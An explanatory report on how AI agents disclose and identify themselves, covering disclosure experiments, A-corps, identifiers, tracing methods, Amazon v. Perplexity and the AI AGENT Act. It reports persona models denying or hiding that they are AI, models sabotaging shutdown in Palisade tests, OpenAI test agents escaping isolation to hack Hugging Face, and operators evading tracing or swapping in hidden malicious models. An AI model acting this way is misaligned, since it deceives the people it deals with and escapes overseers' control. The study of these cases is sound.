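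In its analysis, GovAI also concedes that labels could fail if people ignored them or if most online content came from AI. It might be more useful for a platform to leave labelled agents' likes out of the count than to show readers another label.

### What disclosure does to trust, cooperation and sales

Operators have a commercial reason not to disclose that their bots are machines. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo, Tong and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to receive sales calls from a chatbot or a human worker. The chatbot sold as much as proficient workers when it did not disclose that it was a bot. When it disclosed this before the conversation, purchases fell by about 80%. Customers became curt and thought the bot less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it followed the same kind of script.

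Disclosing later in the call reduced sales less, but New Jersey now requires disclosure at the start, and the EU requires it no later than the first interaction. The drop in sales may be a different size with today's agents, because the calls in the experiment were highly structured and customers have since had years of practice with chatbots. The experiment does show that knowing the caller is a bot can affect a customer's decision to buy, which is what makes an omission material under federal law. If a company hides its bot because customers would otherwise hang up, that motive is strong evidence that the omission is material.

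A second 2019 experiment found a similar effect on cooperation. In *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency–Efficiency Tradeoff in Human–Machine Cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Each participant played with a human or a bot, and the researchers told some participants the truth about their partner and lied to the rest. Bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but they lost this advantage when participants knew they were bots. Participants stayed prejudiced even after experiencing the bot's cooperative play.

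The bots in both studies predate modern language models. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues tested a situation closer to that of an AI agent in *Adverse Reactions to the Use of Large Language Models in Social Interactions* (2025). In their online experiment with 3,552 participants, ChatGPT took over some players' decisions in two-player games with real consequences for the person it replaced. Those players' partners were less fair, less trusting and less cooperative when they knew ChatGPT was deciding, but behaved no worse when they were unsure whether they faced a person or a machine. Participants also delegated more often when their partner would not find out.

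This suggests that disclosure disadvantages principals as well as companies. People treated the agent worse even though a human would bear the result. A law that makes agents identify themselves may therefore leave their users, including people who need an agent because of a disability, with worse deals than people who write for themselves.

Concealment has risks too. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments and finds that people who disclosed using AI in their work were trusted less than those who said nothing. But trust fell further when someone else exposed their AI use. The experiments were about people using AI as a tool, so they are only indirect evidence about agents, but they suggest that concealment preserves trust mainly while it goes undetected.

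Disclosure may also do less against manipulation than lawmakers hope. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues gave about 1,600 Americans an AI-written message on a policy question. They told some participants that an AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it. The messages moved opinions by almost ten percentage points on average. More than nine in ten of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how much the messages persuaded them.

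Together, the studies support a modest case for disclosure. People choose differently when they know they are dealing with a machine, and they are entitled to make that choice, even out of prejudice. There is much weaker evidence that a label protects people from a persuasive argument once they have decided to read it.

### Do models admit to being AI?

Software can show a label every time, but an agent must also answer truthfully when someone asks what it is. Whether it does depends partly on the model, and the instructions that make the model useful can make a true answer less likely. If a company tells a model to be "Dr Patel, a neurosurgeon", the model may stay in character when someone asks what it is.

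Diep (2025), in *Self-Transparency Failures in Expert-Persona LLMs*, tested whether models assigned a professional persona would disclose that they were AI when asked where their expertise came from. The study ran 19,200 trials on 16 open-weight models, which anyone can download. At the first question, models playing a financial adviser disclosed roughly a third of the time, and those playing a neurosurgeon less than 4% of the time. Across all trials, individual models' disclosure rates ranged from 2.8% to 73.6%. Size did not explain the differences. One model with 14 billion parameters disclosed in 61.4% of trials, while one with 70 billion did so in only 4.1%.

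A question about medical training is less direct than "Are you a machine?", so these rates probably understate how often the models would admit to being machines if asked outright. The results also do not show how the leading closed models behave. Still, a patient who asks a surgeon where she trained expects a true answer, and a made-up medical school misleads him as effectively as a flat denial of being a machine. The wide variation between models suggests that their honesty about being machines depends on how developers train them, which is a good reason for the EU to make providers responsible for it.

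### An agent that emails a shop

Suppose Maria wants a second-hand bicycle. Her AI agent emails a small shop, asks about the bicycle's condition and tries to get the price down. Sam, who works there, replies himself and thinks he is writing to Maria.

The agent has probably not broken the law in California, because Maria did not intend to deceive Sam about anything in the messages. Even if she had told the agent to invent a cheaper offer from a rival shop, a private email may not count as "online", which the statute defines as appearing on public-facing websites and applications. AB 1609 regulates large companies' own chatbots, so it does not cover Maria's agent either.

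Maine's law would not cover Sam, because it protects consumers and he is at work. Utah's law would not help him even if he asked whether he was talking to a machine, because only sellers have to answer. Washington's law covers only companion chatbots.

Of the five states' laws, only New Jersey's might apply. It covers bots that communicate "in connection with the sale" of merchandise and does not specify whether the buyer or the seller must be using the bot. If the agent has its own email account, that account looks like a bot, and Maria could face a $2,500 penalty for failing to disclose it at the outset. If the agent writes from her ordinary mailbox, where she still writes many messages herself, the account is probably not a bot. Sam would be equally mistaken in both cases. Legislators were evidently thinking of sellers that deceive buyers, but here the buyer is the one using an agent.

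In the EU, Article 50(1) covers the agent because Sam is a natural person, even though he represents a business, and he has no obvious sign that a machine is writing. On the Commission's reading, the email should carry an AI label and state that the agent acts for Maria. If it doesn't, the provider is responsible, not Maria. She would not need a label if she properly reviewed each draft and sent it herself, because Sam would be dealing with her.

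If the provider builds a proper disclosure into the agent and Maria strips it out, Article 50(1) places no duty on her, and the Act exempts private users from the duties it places on professional ones. The main duty is still better placed on providers, as the EU has done, because one provider can build disclosure into millions of agents, whereas few buyers will read New Jersey's bot law. But the Act also needs a narrower duty on principals not to remove the disclosure.

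## What it means to identify an AI agent

Sam, at the bicycle shop, would learn from an AI label that a machine wrote Maria's email, but not which company made the agent, or whether the machine that agreed a price on Monday is the same one that asks for a refund on Thursday. An agent could reveal any of these facts without revealing the others.

### Five things an identity signal can name

Suppose Nadia runs a bakery and asks her ordering agent to get 200 kilograms of flour by Friday. A company called Pantry provides the agent, which runs on a language model that Pantry rents from a larger developer. The agent makes three copies of itself and sends each to a different mill. The first copy orders 200 kilograms. The second copy, which has no information about that order, hands the bargaining to a specialist agent provided by another company, Haggle. Haggle's agent runs on the same model and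 orders another 200 kilograms. The third copy finds nothing. All the agents shut down that evening, and both orders arrive on Friday.

The second mill could ask five different questions about its customer.

| What the signal names | Answer for the second order | Question it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| That the actor is a machine | It is | Should the mill check the order with a person? |
| The principal | Nadia's bakery | Whom should the mill bill? |
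| The provider | Haggle | Who can repair the product or withdraw it? |
| The model | The one that Pantry and Haggle both rent | Which other agents may have the same fault? |
| The running instance | One session on Haggle's system | What had this agent been told, and what did it do? |

Haggle bargains for hundreds of customers, so the mill could not trace an order to the bakery from Haggle's name alone. Knowing Nadia's name would not explain the double order either, because both orders came from agents working for her. If the mill blocked the model, it would turn away thousands of agents that had done nothing wrong. An engineer could use an instance number to find the right log, but, as with a ship's IMO number, could not tell from the number alone who is responsible.

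Delegation also makes the principal harder to find. Haggle may list Pantry as its customer, and Nadia may appear only in Pantry's records. The mill will learn her name only if each company passes it on.

### Thin and thick identity

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of identity. Thin identity ties an AI system's actions to a human who may have to answer for them, such as its user or its maker. For the flour order, that means finding Nadia or the people behind Pantry and Haggle. Thick identity separates AI systems into distinct agents with stable, coherent goals, so that the law can penalise the agent itself. For the same order, that means working out whether Pantry's copies and Haggle's agent were one agent or several.

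Many lawyers think thin identity is enough. Jack Balkin, for example, argues that the key question is how to divide rights and duties among human beings. Arbel and colleagues reply that the responsible human may be abroad, insolvent or impossible to find, and that even a careful one cannot foresee or watch every decision an agent makes. They compare relying on thin identity alone to a legal system that could punish Walmart for a murder by one of its employees but could not punish the employee.

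Their example of identical twins shows why penalties need thick identity. Betty does wrong, but everyone blames Anna. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. But suppose each twin is happy as long as either gets what she wants. Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes, and the law can deter them only by punishing both. Deterring an agent therefore requires knowing which other agents share its goals.

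None of the five layers supplies that information. Seventeen copies of a model might all be pursuing the same result, or each might be trying to be the one that achieves it. An agent's model, instructions and memory can also change gradually until nothing of the original is left. Researchers cannot yet reliably determine an AI system's goals from its internal workings, and two instances may behave alike for different reasons.

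There is a little experimental evidence on what a model treats as itself. Palisade Research, a safety organisation, found in 2025 that some models sabotaged attempts to shut them down, and did so more often when told that the computer held "the only copy of you" and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that at least some models care about their copies. The result is hard to interpret, though, because telling the models this also made the shutdown sound more final.

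### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues propose to avoid the problem of inspecting an AI system's goals by creating a new legal entity, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp. Humans would own it and AI systems would run it. It could own property, make contracts, and sue or face lawsuits in its own name. It would work roughly like this:

1. A human registers the A-corp and discloses who owns it.
2. The owner gives a secret master key to an AI manager.
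3. The manager issues limited permissions, called tokens, to other AI systems. One token might let an instance read network settings, while another might allow purchases of up to $100.
4. A bank or seller checks the token against a public registry before dealing with the agent.
5. If something goes wrong, investigators trace the token back to the master key, the A-corp and its owner.

The law would treat anything done with a valid token as the A-corp's own act. The A-corp could not defend itself by arguing that a subordinate had exceeded its instructions, because the law would not recognise the subordinate as a separate actor. Owners would normally risk only what they had put into the A-corp, as shareholders do. Courts could still hold owners personally liable, for example for ordering a wrongful act or leaving the A-corp with too little money.

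This arrangement provides thin identity through the ownership record. Thick identity is supposed to emerge over time. An AI manager needs money and computing power to achieve anything, and it would lose them if another system misused the A-corp's key. It therefore has reason to share broad powers only with systems that have the same goals, and to give the rest narrow tokens. A-corps whose managers choose badly will fail. Those that survive should each pursue a consistent set of goals, and a fine would then affect the systems that made the decision.

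The argument for thick identity has a gap. Copies of one model might run thousands of A-corps for different owners, with each copy content if any of them succeeds. If a court then empties one A-corp, the other copies can carry on, as one twin, Betty, can when only Anna is punished. Arbel and colleagues say their scheme can govern copies that care about one another if they are in the same A-corp. But owners will want separate A-corps for their own businesses, whatever the copies' goals are. The problem is smaller if each owner's instructions give the copies different goals, which is plausible, though nobody has shown it.

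An A-corp's owner can also take its money out as dividends, and an AI manager that expects this has less reason to protect its assets. Arbel and colleagues suggest that owners of successful A-corps might pay their AI managers a kind of salary by letting them spend some of the assets on their own goals. Many owners would probably find it strange to pay for an AI's goals.

### Three objections to A-corps

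Some critics will object that fines work on people because people feel fear and loss, and software feels neither. Arbel and colleagues answer that their argument depends only on how software behaves. An agent that changes its plan when a tool becomes expensive can do the same when a breach of contract becomes expensive. They have built an online simulation in which models respond to changes in legal penalties. This is a good answer to the charge that they treat machines as people, but it is weaker evidence that an agent in the middle of a task will give weight to a lawsuit that may come a year later.

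Another worry is that an AI system might behave well only until it is powerful enough to misbehave, and that an A-corp would help it gather resources in the meantime. The reply is that misaligned systems would seek resources anyway, and that an A-corp's holdings are visible and can be legally confiscated. Honest trade would also give such a system a better alternative to going rogue, and other A-corps would have reasons to help stop it. But a patient system would look exactly like a law-abiding A-corp until it misbehaved, so a court would have no grounds to confiscate its holdings while confiscation could still work.

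A-corps might also leave AI systems in control of much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues point out that the profits of automation will go to someone in any case, perhaps to a few technology companies, and that governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money. They expect humans to keep political control through voting and regulation. People who fear gradual disempowerment doubt this, because they expect political influence to follow economic power.

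The registry and the keys would connect an action to a human owner even if no AI system ever responded to a fine, and they are the part of the proposal most worth building.

### Making an identifier checkable

*IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, was an early proposal to give each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, an identifier linked to information about the system. Similarly, each aircraft has its own registration and belongs to a type whose properties are known. A customer could use the identifier to look up a system's safety certificates, and an investigator could use it to find out whom to contact after an accident. Chan and colleagues thought identifiers most useful where an agent can have large effects, for example when it moves money or contacts people.

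An identifier is little use if anyone can copy it. Engineers have mostly used digital signatures to deal with this, as in the digital red cross. Under an internet standard called HTTP Message Signatures, an agent signs parts of each web request with its provider's key, and the website checks the signature. In 2025 the IETF set up a working group called Web Bot Auth to adapt such methods to automated traffic.

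A valid signature ties the request to the provider's key, but it does not show which customer the agent is working for, or whether that customer wanted the request. If someone steals the key, their requests will pass the check until the provider revokes the key.

Delegation requires a different credential. Many websites use OAuth, in which an account holder approves limited access and the service issues a token for it. A token can restrict an agent to certain actions and expire after an hour, and the account holder can cancel it early. If Nadia had approved a single token for 200 kilograms of flour, and both mills had checked how much of that allowance remained, the second order would have failed. Separate tokens for each copy of the agent would not have prevented the mistake, because each order would have been within its own token's limit.

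*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) lists the main technical standards and products now in use. The Model Context Protocol, last revised in July 2026, connects agents to tools and data. The Agent2Agent Protocol lets agents communicate with each other. OAuth 2.1 handles permissions, SPIFFE gives verifiable identities to running programs, and Microsoft's Entra Agent ID manages the agents inside an organisation. According to the paper, these can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether the person who gave the permission had the authority to do so. For example, an apprentice who knows a bakery's password can issue a valid token without having the authority to give that permission.

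An agent's model is harder to verify than its cryptographic key. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* that someone could register a valid identifier, build a good reputation, and then secretly swap in a malicious model. SPIFFE would not reveal the swap, because it identifies the machine or software container and not the model running in it. The paper's own design combines a fingerprint of the model, a record of the agent's behaviour, a cryptographic identity, and a delegation from a human. The behavioural record is meant to expose a swap by showing that the agent no longer performs as its declared model should. This may catch a crude replacement, but a model altered to misbehave only in rare circumstances could go undetected for a long time.

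Registries link an agent to a responsible person, but they do not all record the same one. An A-corp registry would list owners. Blycha and colleagues want a registry that ties each AI system to one or more identified legal persons. The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in the United States in July 2026, would require the providers of certain consumer agents to register with the Federal Trade Commission before using large platforms' interfaces. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the bill would also have NIST, the government's standards institute, choose or develop open protocols for verifying an agent's identity, registration status and actions, and for granting and withdrawing a user's consent. A registry of providers would let the mill identify Haggle, but the mill would still need Haggle's and Pantry's records to identify Nadia.

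| Scheme | What a successful check proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed web request | Someone with the provider's key sent it | The principal; whether a thief has the key |
| Delegation token | An account approved this kind of action | Whether the person at the account had authority; whether the agent understood the task |
| Program identity, such as SPIFFE | Which machine or container is running | The model and the principal |
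| Model fingerprint | Which model the agent claims to use | Whether that model is running; which of its many users sent the request |
| Registry entry | Who has registered as answerable | Whether this agent is the registered one, unless it also proves that it holds the key |

### How many agents identify themselves?

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, examined 30 widely used agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio. For 21 of them, it found no documented policy of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI. The other nine do not necessarily all disclose it. The makers of business platforms, for instance, generally leave disclosure to the companies that deploy their agents.

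Of the 30 agents, seven publish both a stable name for their software and the internet addresses they use, so a website can recognise them. Six use names like those of the Chrome browser and connect from home or local addresses, which makes their visits look human, though an agent that runs inside a browser on its user's own computer may look this way without any effort to deceive. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests, using a standard that makes agents recognisable. Developers have been much faster to adopt the Model Context Protocol, which makes agents more capable and which 20 of the 30 support.

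The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* explains that the researchers relied on public information, did not test how the agents behave, and stopped collecting data at the end of 2025. They asked the companies for corrections, but only four gave substantive comments. Some agents may therefore disclose more than their documentation suggests. The EU's disclosure duty has also taken effect since the data was collected. Still, website operators have to rely on what developers publish. Leon Staufer, the lead author, concluded in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that site operators "can no longer distinguish" between human visitors, legitimate agents and bots that copy content.

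### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 AI agents broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The earliest action the company recovered dates from 9 July, according to the blogger Dubach. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to "an autonomous AI agent system". The company had therefore identified the attacker as a machine within a week of that action. But it did not know which model was involved, or even whether the attackers used a hosted model or ran their own, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*.

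The attacker's identity became known on 21 July, when OpenAI announced that its own models had hacked Hugging Face during a test (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). That was 12 days after the first recovered action and five days after Hugging Face's public statement. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* instead counts the delay from the weekend of 11 July.

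Three of the five questions should have been easy to answer in this case, because OpenAI was the model's developer, the provider and, in effect, the principal. Telling the instances apart was a much larger job and mattered less to Hugging Face. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, investigators at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, later concluded that about 700 agents had carried out the attack.

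Signed requests would probably not have shortened the delay. The agents had escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be isolated, so nobody would have equipped them to identify themselves to outside websites. Voluntary signatures only help websites recognise agents whose operators want them to be recognised, so investigators also need a way to trace agents that do not identify themselves.

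### Tracing an agent that does not identify itself

Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose such a method. The victim of a harmful agent can see what it does but not which account is paying for its model. The company that hosts the model has the account records but cannot see what the agent does elsewhere. The method links the two:

1. An authorised investigator plants distinctive material where the agent will read it, and notes the time.
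2. The investigator asks companies that host models to search their logs for that material within a narrow window around that time.
3. A company that finds a match identifies the account. It can then warn or suspend the customer, or respond to a court order.

If the operator is not trying to hide, the planted material can be a made-up reference code. An operator who is hiding can use software to reword everything before it reaches the model, which would destroy the code. For such cases, Chocron and colleagues plant a secret combination of ordinary features that survive rewording, such as a caller's mood and habits of speech. They tested this on computer-generated conversations, web pages, and exercises in which an agent hacks a practice website. In the main comparison, they planted five features and counted a match if a classifier found at least three in a conversation, or four in the other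 settings.

| | Conversations | Web pages | Hacking exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked sessions found, no evasion | 96.4% | 96.9% | 96.4% |
| Found after general rewording | 83.1% | 96.2% | 92.9% |
| Found after the operator rewrites every feature on the known list | 19.2% | 93.9% | 71.4% |
| Unmarked sessions wrongly matched | 1.5% | 10.6% | 3.6% |

The method works against careless operators, but a determined one can defeat it in conversation, although evasion makes the agent less useful. In a version with nine planted features, targeted rewriting removed 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers from the messages, and the investigators still found 84.7% of the marked conversations. An operator could instead discard every input that looked suspicious, but in one test this discarded 84% of ordinary conversations, which would also reduce the harm a scammer could do.

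Even a low error rate produces many false matches when the search covers thousands of conversations. If 10,000 conversations are under way in the time window, a 1.5% error rate produces about 150 wrong matches alongside the right one. With nine features and a stricter threshold, the rate falls to 0.2%, or about 20 wrong matches, but the search then finds only 79% of marked conversations. Investigators could narrow the list by repeating the test with new features. Chocron and colleagues describe the output as a ranked list of candidates for review, and it would be reckless to suspend an account on one match alone.

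The method also does not work when an agent's operator runs the model on his own computers. It identifies only an account, which may be stolen or registered under a false name. It might have helped Hugging Face if OpenAI's searchable logs included its internal tests, but Hugging Face would first have had to ask every likely company to search its logs.

### The undisclosed principal

English and American law have long allowed an agent to make a contract without revealing that he is acting for someone else. The person he acts for, called an undisclosed principal, can normally enforce the contract and has to honour it. For example, a developer who wants five adjoining plots may buy them through an agent who does not mention him, because the last owner to sell would otherwise raise the price.

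An undisclosed principal cannot enforce a contract whose terms exclude him, and generally cannot enforce one if the other side had good reason to care whom it was dealing with. In *Said v. Butt* (1920), a theatre critic knew that a theatre would not sell him a ticket for a first night, so a friend bought one for him. An English judge held that the critic had no contract with the theatre. An agent can usually stay silent about whom he represents, but he must not lie about it. A false answer to a direct question may let the other side cancel the contract.

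The European Commission's view is that an AI agent should name the person it acts for, which a human agent generally need not do. A good reason for the difference is that a human agent who conceals his principal is himself bound by the contract, so the seller can sue him if the principal disappears, whereas an AI agent has no money and cannot be sued. American agency law treats a computer program as a tool of the person using it, which makes that person the contracting party but does not help the seller find her. The AI AGENT Act would not settle the matter either, because it does not address when an agent's actions legally bind its user, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes.

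But the seller does not always need to know the owner's name. Under Arbel and colleagues' proposal, the seller would see a valid A-corp credential, and the owner's identity would ordinarily stay hidden unless investigators needed it. They compare this to a card payment, in which the shop checks the card and the bank knows the customer. The seller could sue the A-corp instead of the human intermediary. A provider could also give the seller someone to sue, without any new kind of company, by agreeing to pay if its customer does not.

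That would be enough for most everyday purchases, and it would protect buyers with good reasons for privacy. The mill does not need to know that the flour is for Nadia if Haggle guarantees the bill. A landlord choosing a tenant or a bank making a loan does need the name, because the risk depends on the person. The Commission's approach requires more disclosure than the mill needs, but it is simpler to apply and, until someone reliable guarantees an agent's promises, safer for the people who deal with the agent.

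## Whether an unidentified agent can be refused access

A mill can refuse to sell to an agent until it learns whom the agent represents, but a website can do the same only if it notices that its visitor is an agent. The leading American case is *Amazon v. Perplexity*, about a shopping assistant that worked inside customers' Amazon accounts without identifying itself to Amazon.

### An assistant that looked like a customer

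Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet. It has an optional Assistant that can find a product and buy it when the user asks. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains how the parts communicate:

1. The browser, which runs on the user's computer, requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
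3. The servers work out the next step and send back instructions.
4. The Assistant carries out the instructions in the browser, which contacts Amazon again.

Browsers normally send each website a short line of text, called the user-agent string, that names the software making the request. Before Perplexity released its Comet browser, Amazon told the company it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products to use the Amazon store. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon identify and block Comet's assistant. Amazon tried technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter, then sued in November 2025.

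Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian statute. The CFAA makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it, and lets victims sue if they have lost at least $5,000. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept the Assistant off Amazon's site during the case. She thought the question was close but found that Amazon would probably win because it had not authorised Perplexity's access. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* explains that, in her view, the users' permission did not replace Amazon's. The appeals court paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

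### The Ninth Circuit's reasoning

On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, vacated the injunction. It decided who had accessed Amazon's computers, but not whether the Assistant had authorisation.

The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and the judges held that this means a person who enters a computer system. The Assistant did not qualify because, however advanced, it is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Perplexity, as a company, could in principle be liable, but its servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. The judges did not think receiving screenshots and sending instructions counted as entering Amazon's system. They concluded that the user had accessed the site, with the Assistant's help.

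The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve ambiguities in criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. Under Amazon's theory, a customer might commit a crime by helping Perplexity gain access. The Californian claim failed for the same reason as the federal one. Amazon's evidence of harm was also weak, since part of its argument was that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product for the customer.

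On this reasoning, it made no difference that the Assistant had not identified itself. This might have affected whether the access was authorised, but the court did not address that question.

Much depended on Comet's design. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the same court held a company liable under the CFAA after its own systems had caused messages to be sent on Facebook, whereas every Comet request passes through the user's computer. This distinction is easy to apply but hard to justify as policy, because the same purchase for the same customer could be lawful or unlawful depending on which machine sent the request. It also favours a design that makes agents hard to recognise, since an agent in the user's own browser looks much like the user.

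The judges limited their ruling, writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." They left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, and whether a developer with more control over its agent might itself be accessing a site. They also decided only whether Amazon was likely to succeed on the evidence so far, and a trial could produce different facts.

### Terms of service and the return to the trial court

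In a footnote, the court added that its decision does not impair Amazon's ability to regulate access through "private terms of service for its users". Amazon can therefore still forbid its customers to send unidentified agents, and may be able to enforce that rule under contract law.

Contract claims can succeed where claims under the CFAA, the anti-hacking law, fail. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit held that hiQ, a company that copied public LinkedIn profiles, had probably not broken that law. Ropes & Gray notes that a trial judge later found hiQ in breach of LinkedIn's user agreement, partly for using fake profiles. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

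But Amazon's terms bind its customers most directly. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, says in comments on McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) that if the ruling means the user is the one who accesses the site, Amazon might bring claims against the user. He worries that people could take on serious legal risk by visiting sites without first checking their terms. Amazon would probably rather close a shopper's account than sue, but that is still a real penalty for using a browser Amazon doesn't allow.

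Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but the court left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint in the trial court. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that the complaint relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. If the disputed statement concerns how Comet connects to Amazon, the accusation could undermine the factual basis of the August ruling.

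Amazon also acted without going to court. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Customers who sent Muse to shop saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating Amazon's conditions of use. Amazon objected that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent cannot see users' passwords. The August ruling did not prevent the block, because it limited Amazon's claims against Perplexity but gave agents no right of access.

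### The case for each side

Amazon's argument for excluding agents that hide what they are has four steps:

1. A website's owner may decide who uses its computers and on what terms.
2. The owner can apply those terms only to visitors it can recognise.
3. An agent working through a customer's browser looks like the customer unless it identifies itself.
4. By hiding, the agent takes the decision away from the owner, so the law should let the owner exclude it.

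Amazon argued in its request for a rehearing, which MLex (2026) summarises, that site owners are entitled to guard against agents' "rogue actions" and are best placed to do so. An Amazon spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she said should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

Perplexity and its supporters start from the user's rights:

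1. The user has permission to use her account.
2. The agent does only what she asks, and her own browser sends the requests.
3. Her permission therefore covers the agent, as it covers a browser feature that fills in her address.
4. A site that can recognise agents can block them, including those that compete with its own services.
5. If the law made access depend on identification, it would give sites a veto over their competitors.

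Perplexity told the court that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertisements (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, Mozilla and others made the broader argument that an anti-hacking law should not give companies a veto over how the public uses their websites (EFF, 2026, *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation*). They added that most Amazon pages are open to anyone and that Comet keeps passwords on the user's device.

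The second step of Amazon's argument is too strong. A site can limit how many orders any account places in an hour without knowing whether a machine is placing them. Amazon also blocked Muse, which it complains does not identify itself. An agent running in the user's own browser may be harder to block. Some sensible measures do require a site to recognise the agent, such as warning its provider about a fault or suspending one faulty product without shutting out its users.

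The other side's argument is weakest at its second step. Someone who looks at her own order history does not normally send a picture of it to another company, but the Assistant may. An agent can also misunderstand her or follow instructions that a dishonest seller has hidden in a page. The user, who chose the agent, bears most of these risks, but a shop may have to deal with the refunds and complaints.

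The fear that sites will block agents is well founded. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents. Amazon complains, among other things, that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages, which is at least partly a commercial concern. This is an argument against letting sites refuse agents for any reason. A law could require agents to identify themselves while restricting the grounds on which a large site may turn them away.

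### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, combines those two rules. Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), the discussion draft published in June, would apply to online platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers. It would work as follows:

1. An agent's provider registers with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which may let it do so by attesting to its own compliance. The FTC or a recognised certification body then has 180 days to evaluate the registration.
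2. A user designates the agent as her representative, and can withdraw that authority at any time.
3. The agent requests access in a form that lets the platform verify that the request is on her behalf.
4. The platform gives the agent access "on the same terms as a user", but no greater access than she has.

The platform could refuse an agent whose provider had not registered, one that repeatedly facilitated fraud, or one whose user had withdrawn consent. It could also set privacy and security standards, but only as far as reasonably necessary to address a threat, and would have to file them with the FTC. If it refused an agent for failing to meet these standards, it would have to explain why and give the provider time, provisionally 14 days, to fix the problem. The provider could appeal to the FTC. Any fees for heavy use would have to be proportionate to the platform's costs and risks. A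 platform that gave its own agent a working interface would have to offer competitors an equivalent one.

In return, providers would have to ensure that their agents protect users' data, avoid profiting at users' expense, and keep records of their actions. No contract could waive these duties, and the FTC could deregister a provider that violated them.

These provisions answer the objection about competitors better than a duty to identify alone would. They also give Amazon much of what it says it wants, since an agent would have to identify itself and prove that its user had authorized it. But Amazon could no longer refuse every outside agent as a matter of business policy, a power its spokesperson had defended.

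The draft treats even a user who operates an agent solely for herself as a provider, so she would have to register before using the interface. Self-attestation might make registration easy, but a programmer with a home-made shopping script would still take on duties designed for companies.

The bill is also an awkward fit for Comet. Davis Wright Tremaine observes that it does not address agents that control a user's browser and act as the user. The bill would give registered agents a separate means of access, so an agent like Comet's could keep using ordinary user access without any right to do so, and the platform could keep trying to detect and block it.

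Warner introduced the bill on 21 July 2026 as its only listed sponsor, and the Senate referred it to its commerce committee, according to the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026). The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

### How far the ship comparison goes

Under the bill, registering an agent would have some of the same effects as registering a ship. In both cases, registration is a signal that creates a legal status. It gives protection that the unregistered lack and imposes duties, and deregistration removes the protection.

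| | Merchant ship | Agent under the AI AGENT Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who keeps the register | Any state willing to accept the ship | The FTC |
| What registration earns | Other states normally may not board it on the high seas | Large platforms must normally admit it |
| Who owes duties in return | Mainly the flag state | The provider |
| What deregistration removes | The flag state's protection, unless another state registers the ship | The right to use the platforms' interfaces |

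However, a flag protects a ship from interference by other states in waters that nobody owns, while the bill would let an agent into computers that belong to someone else. A closer maritime parallel would be a right to enter foreign ports, which international law generally lets states refuse. Platforms can therefore fairly ask for more justification for admitting an agent than a navy can for leaving a registered ship alone. The bill's justification is the user's existing right to be on the site, which has no real equivalent for ships.

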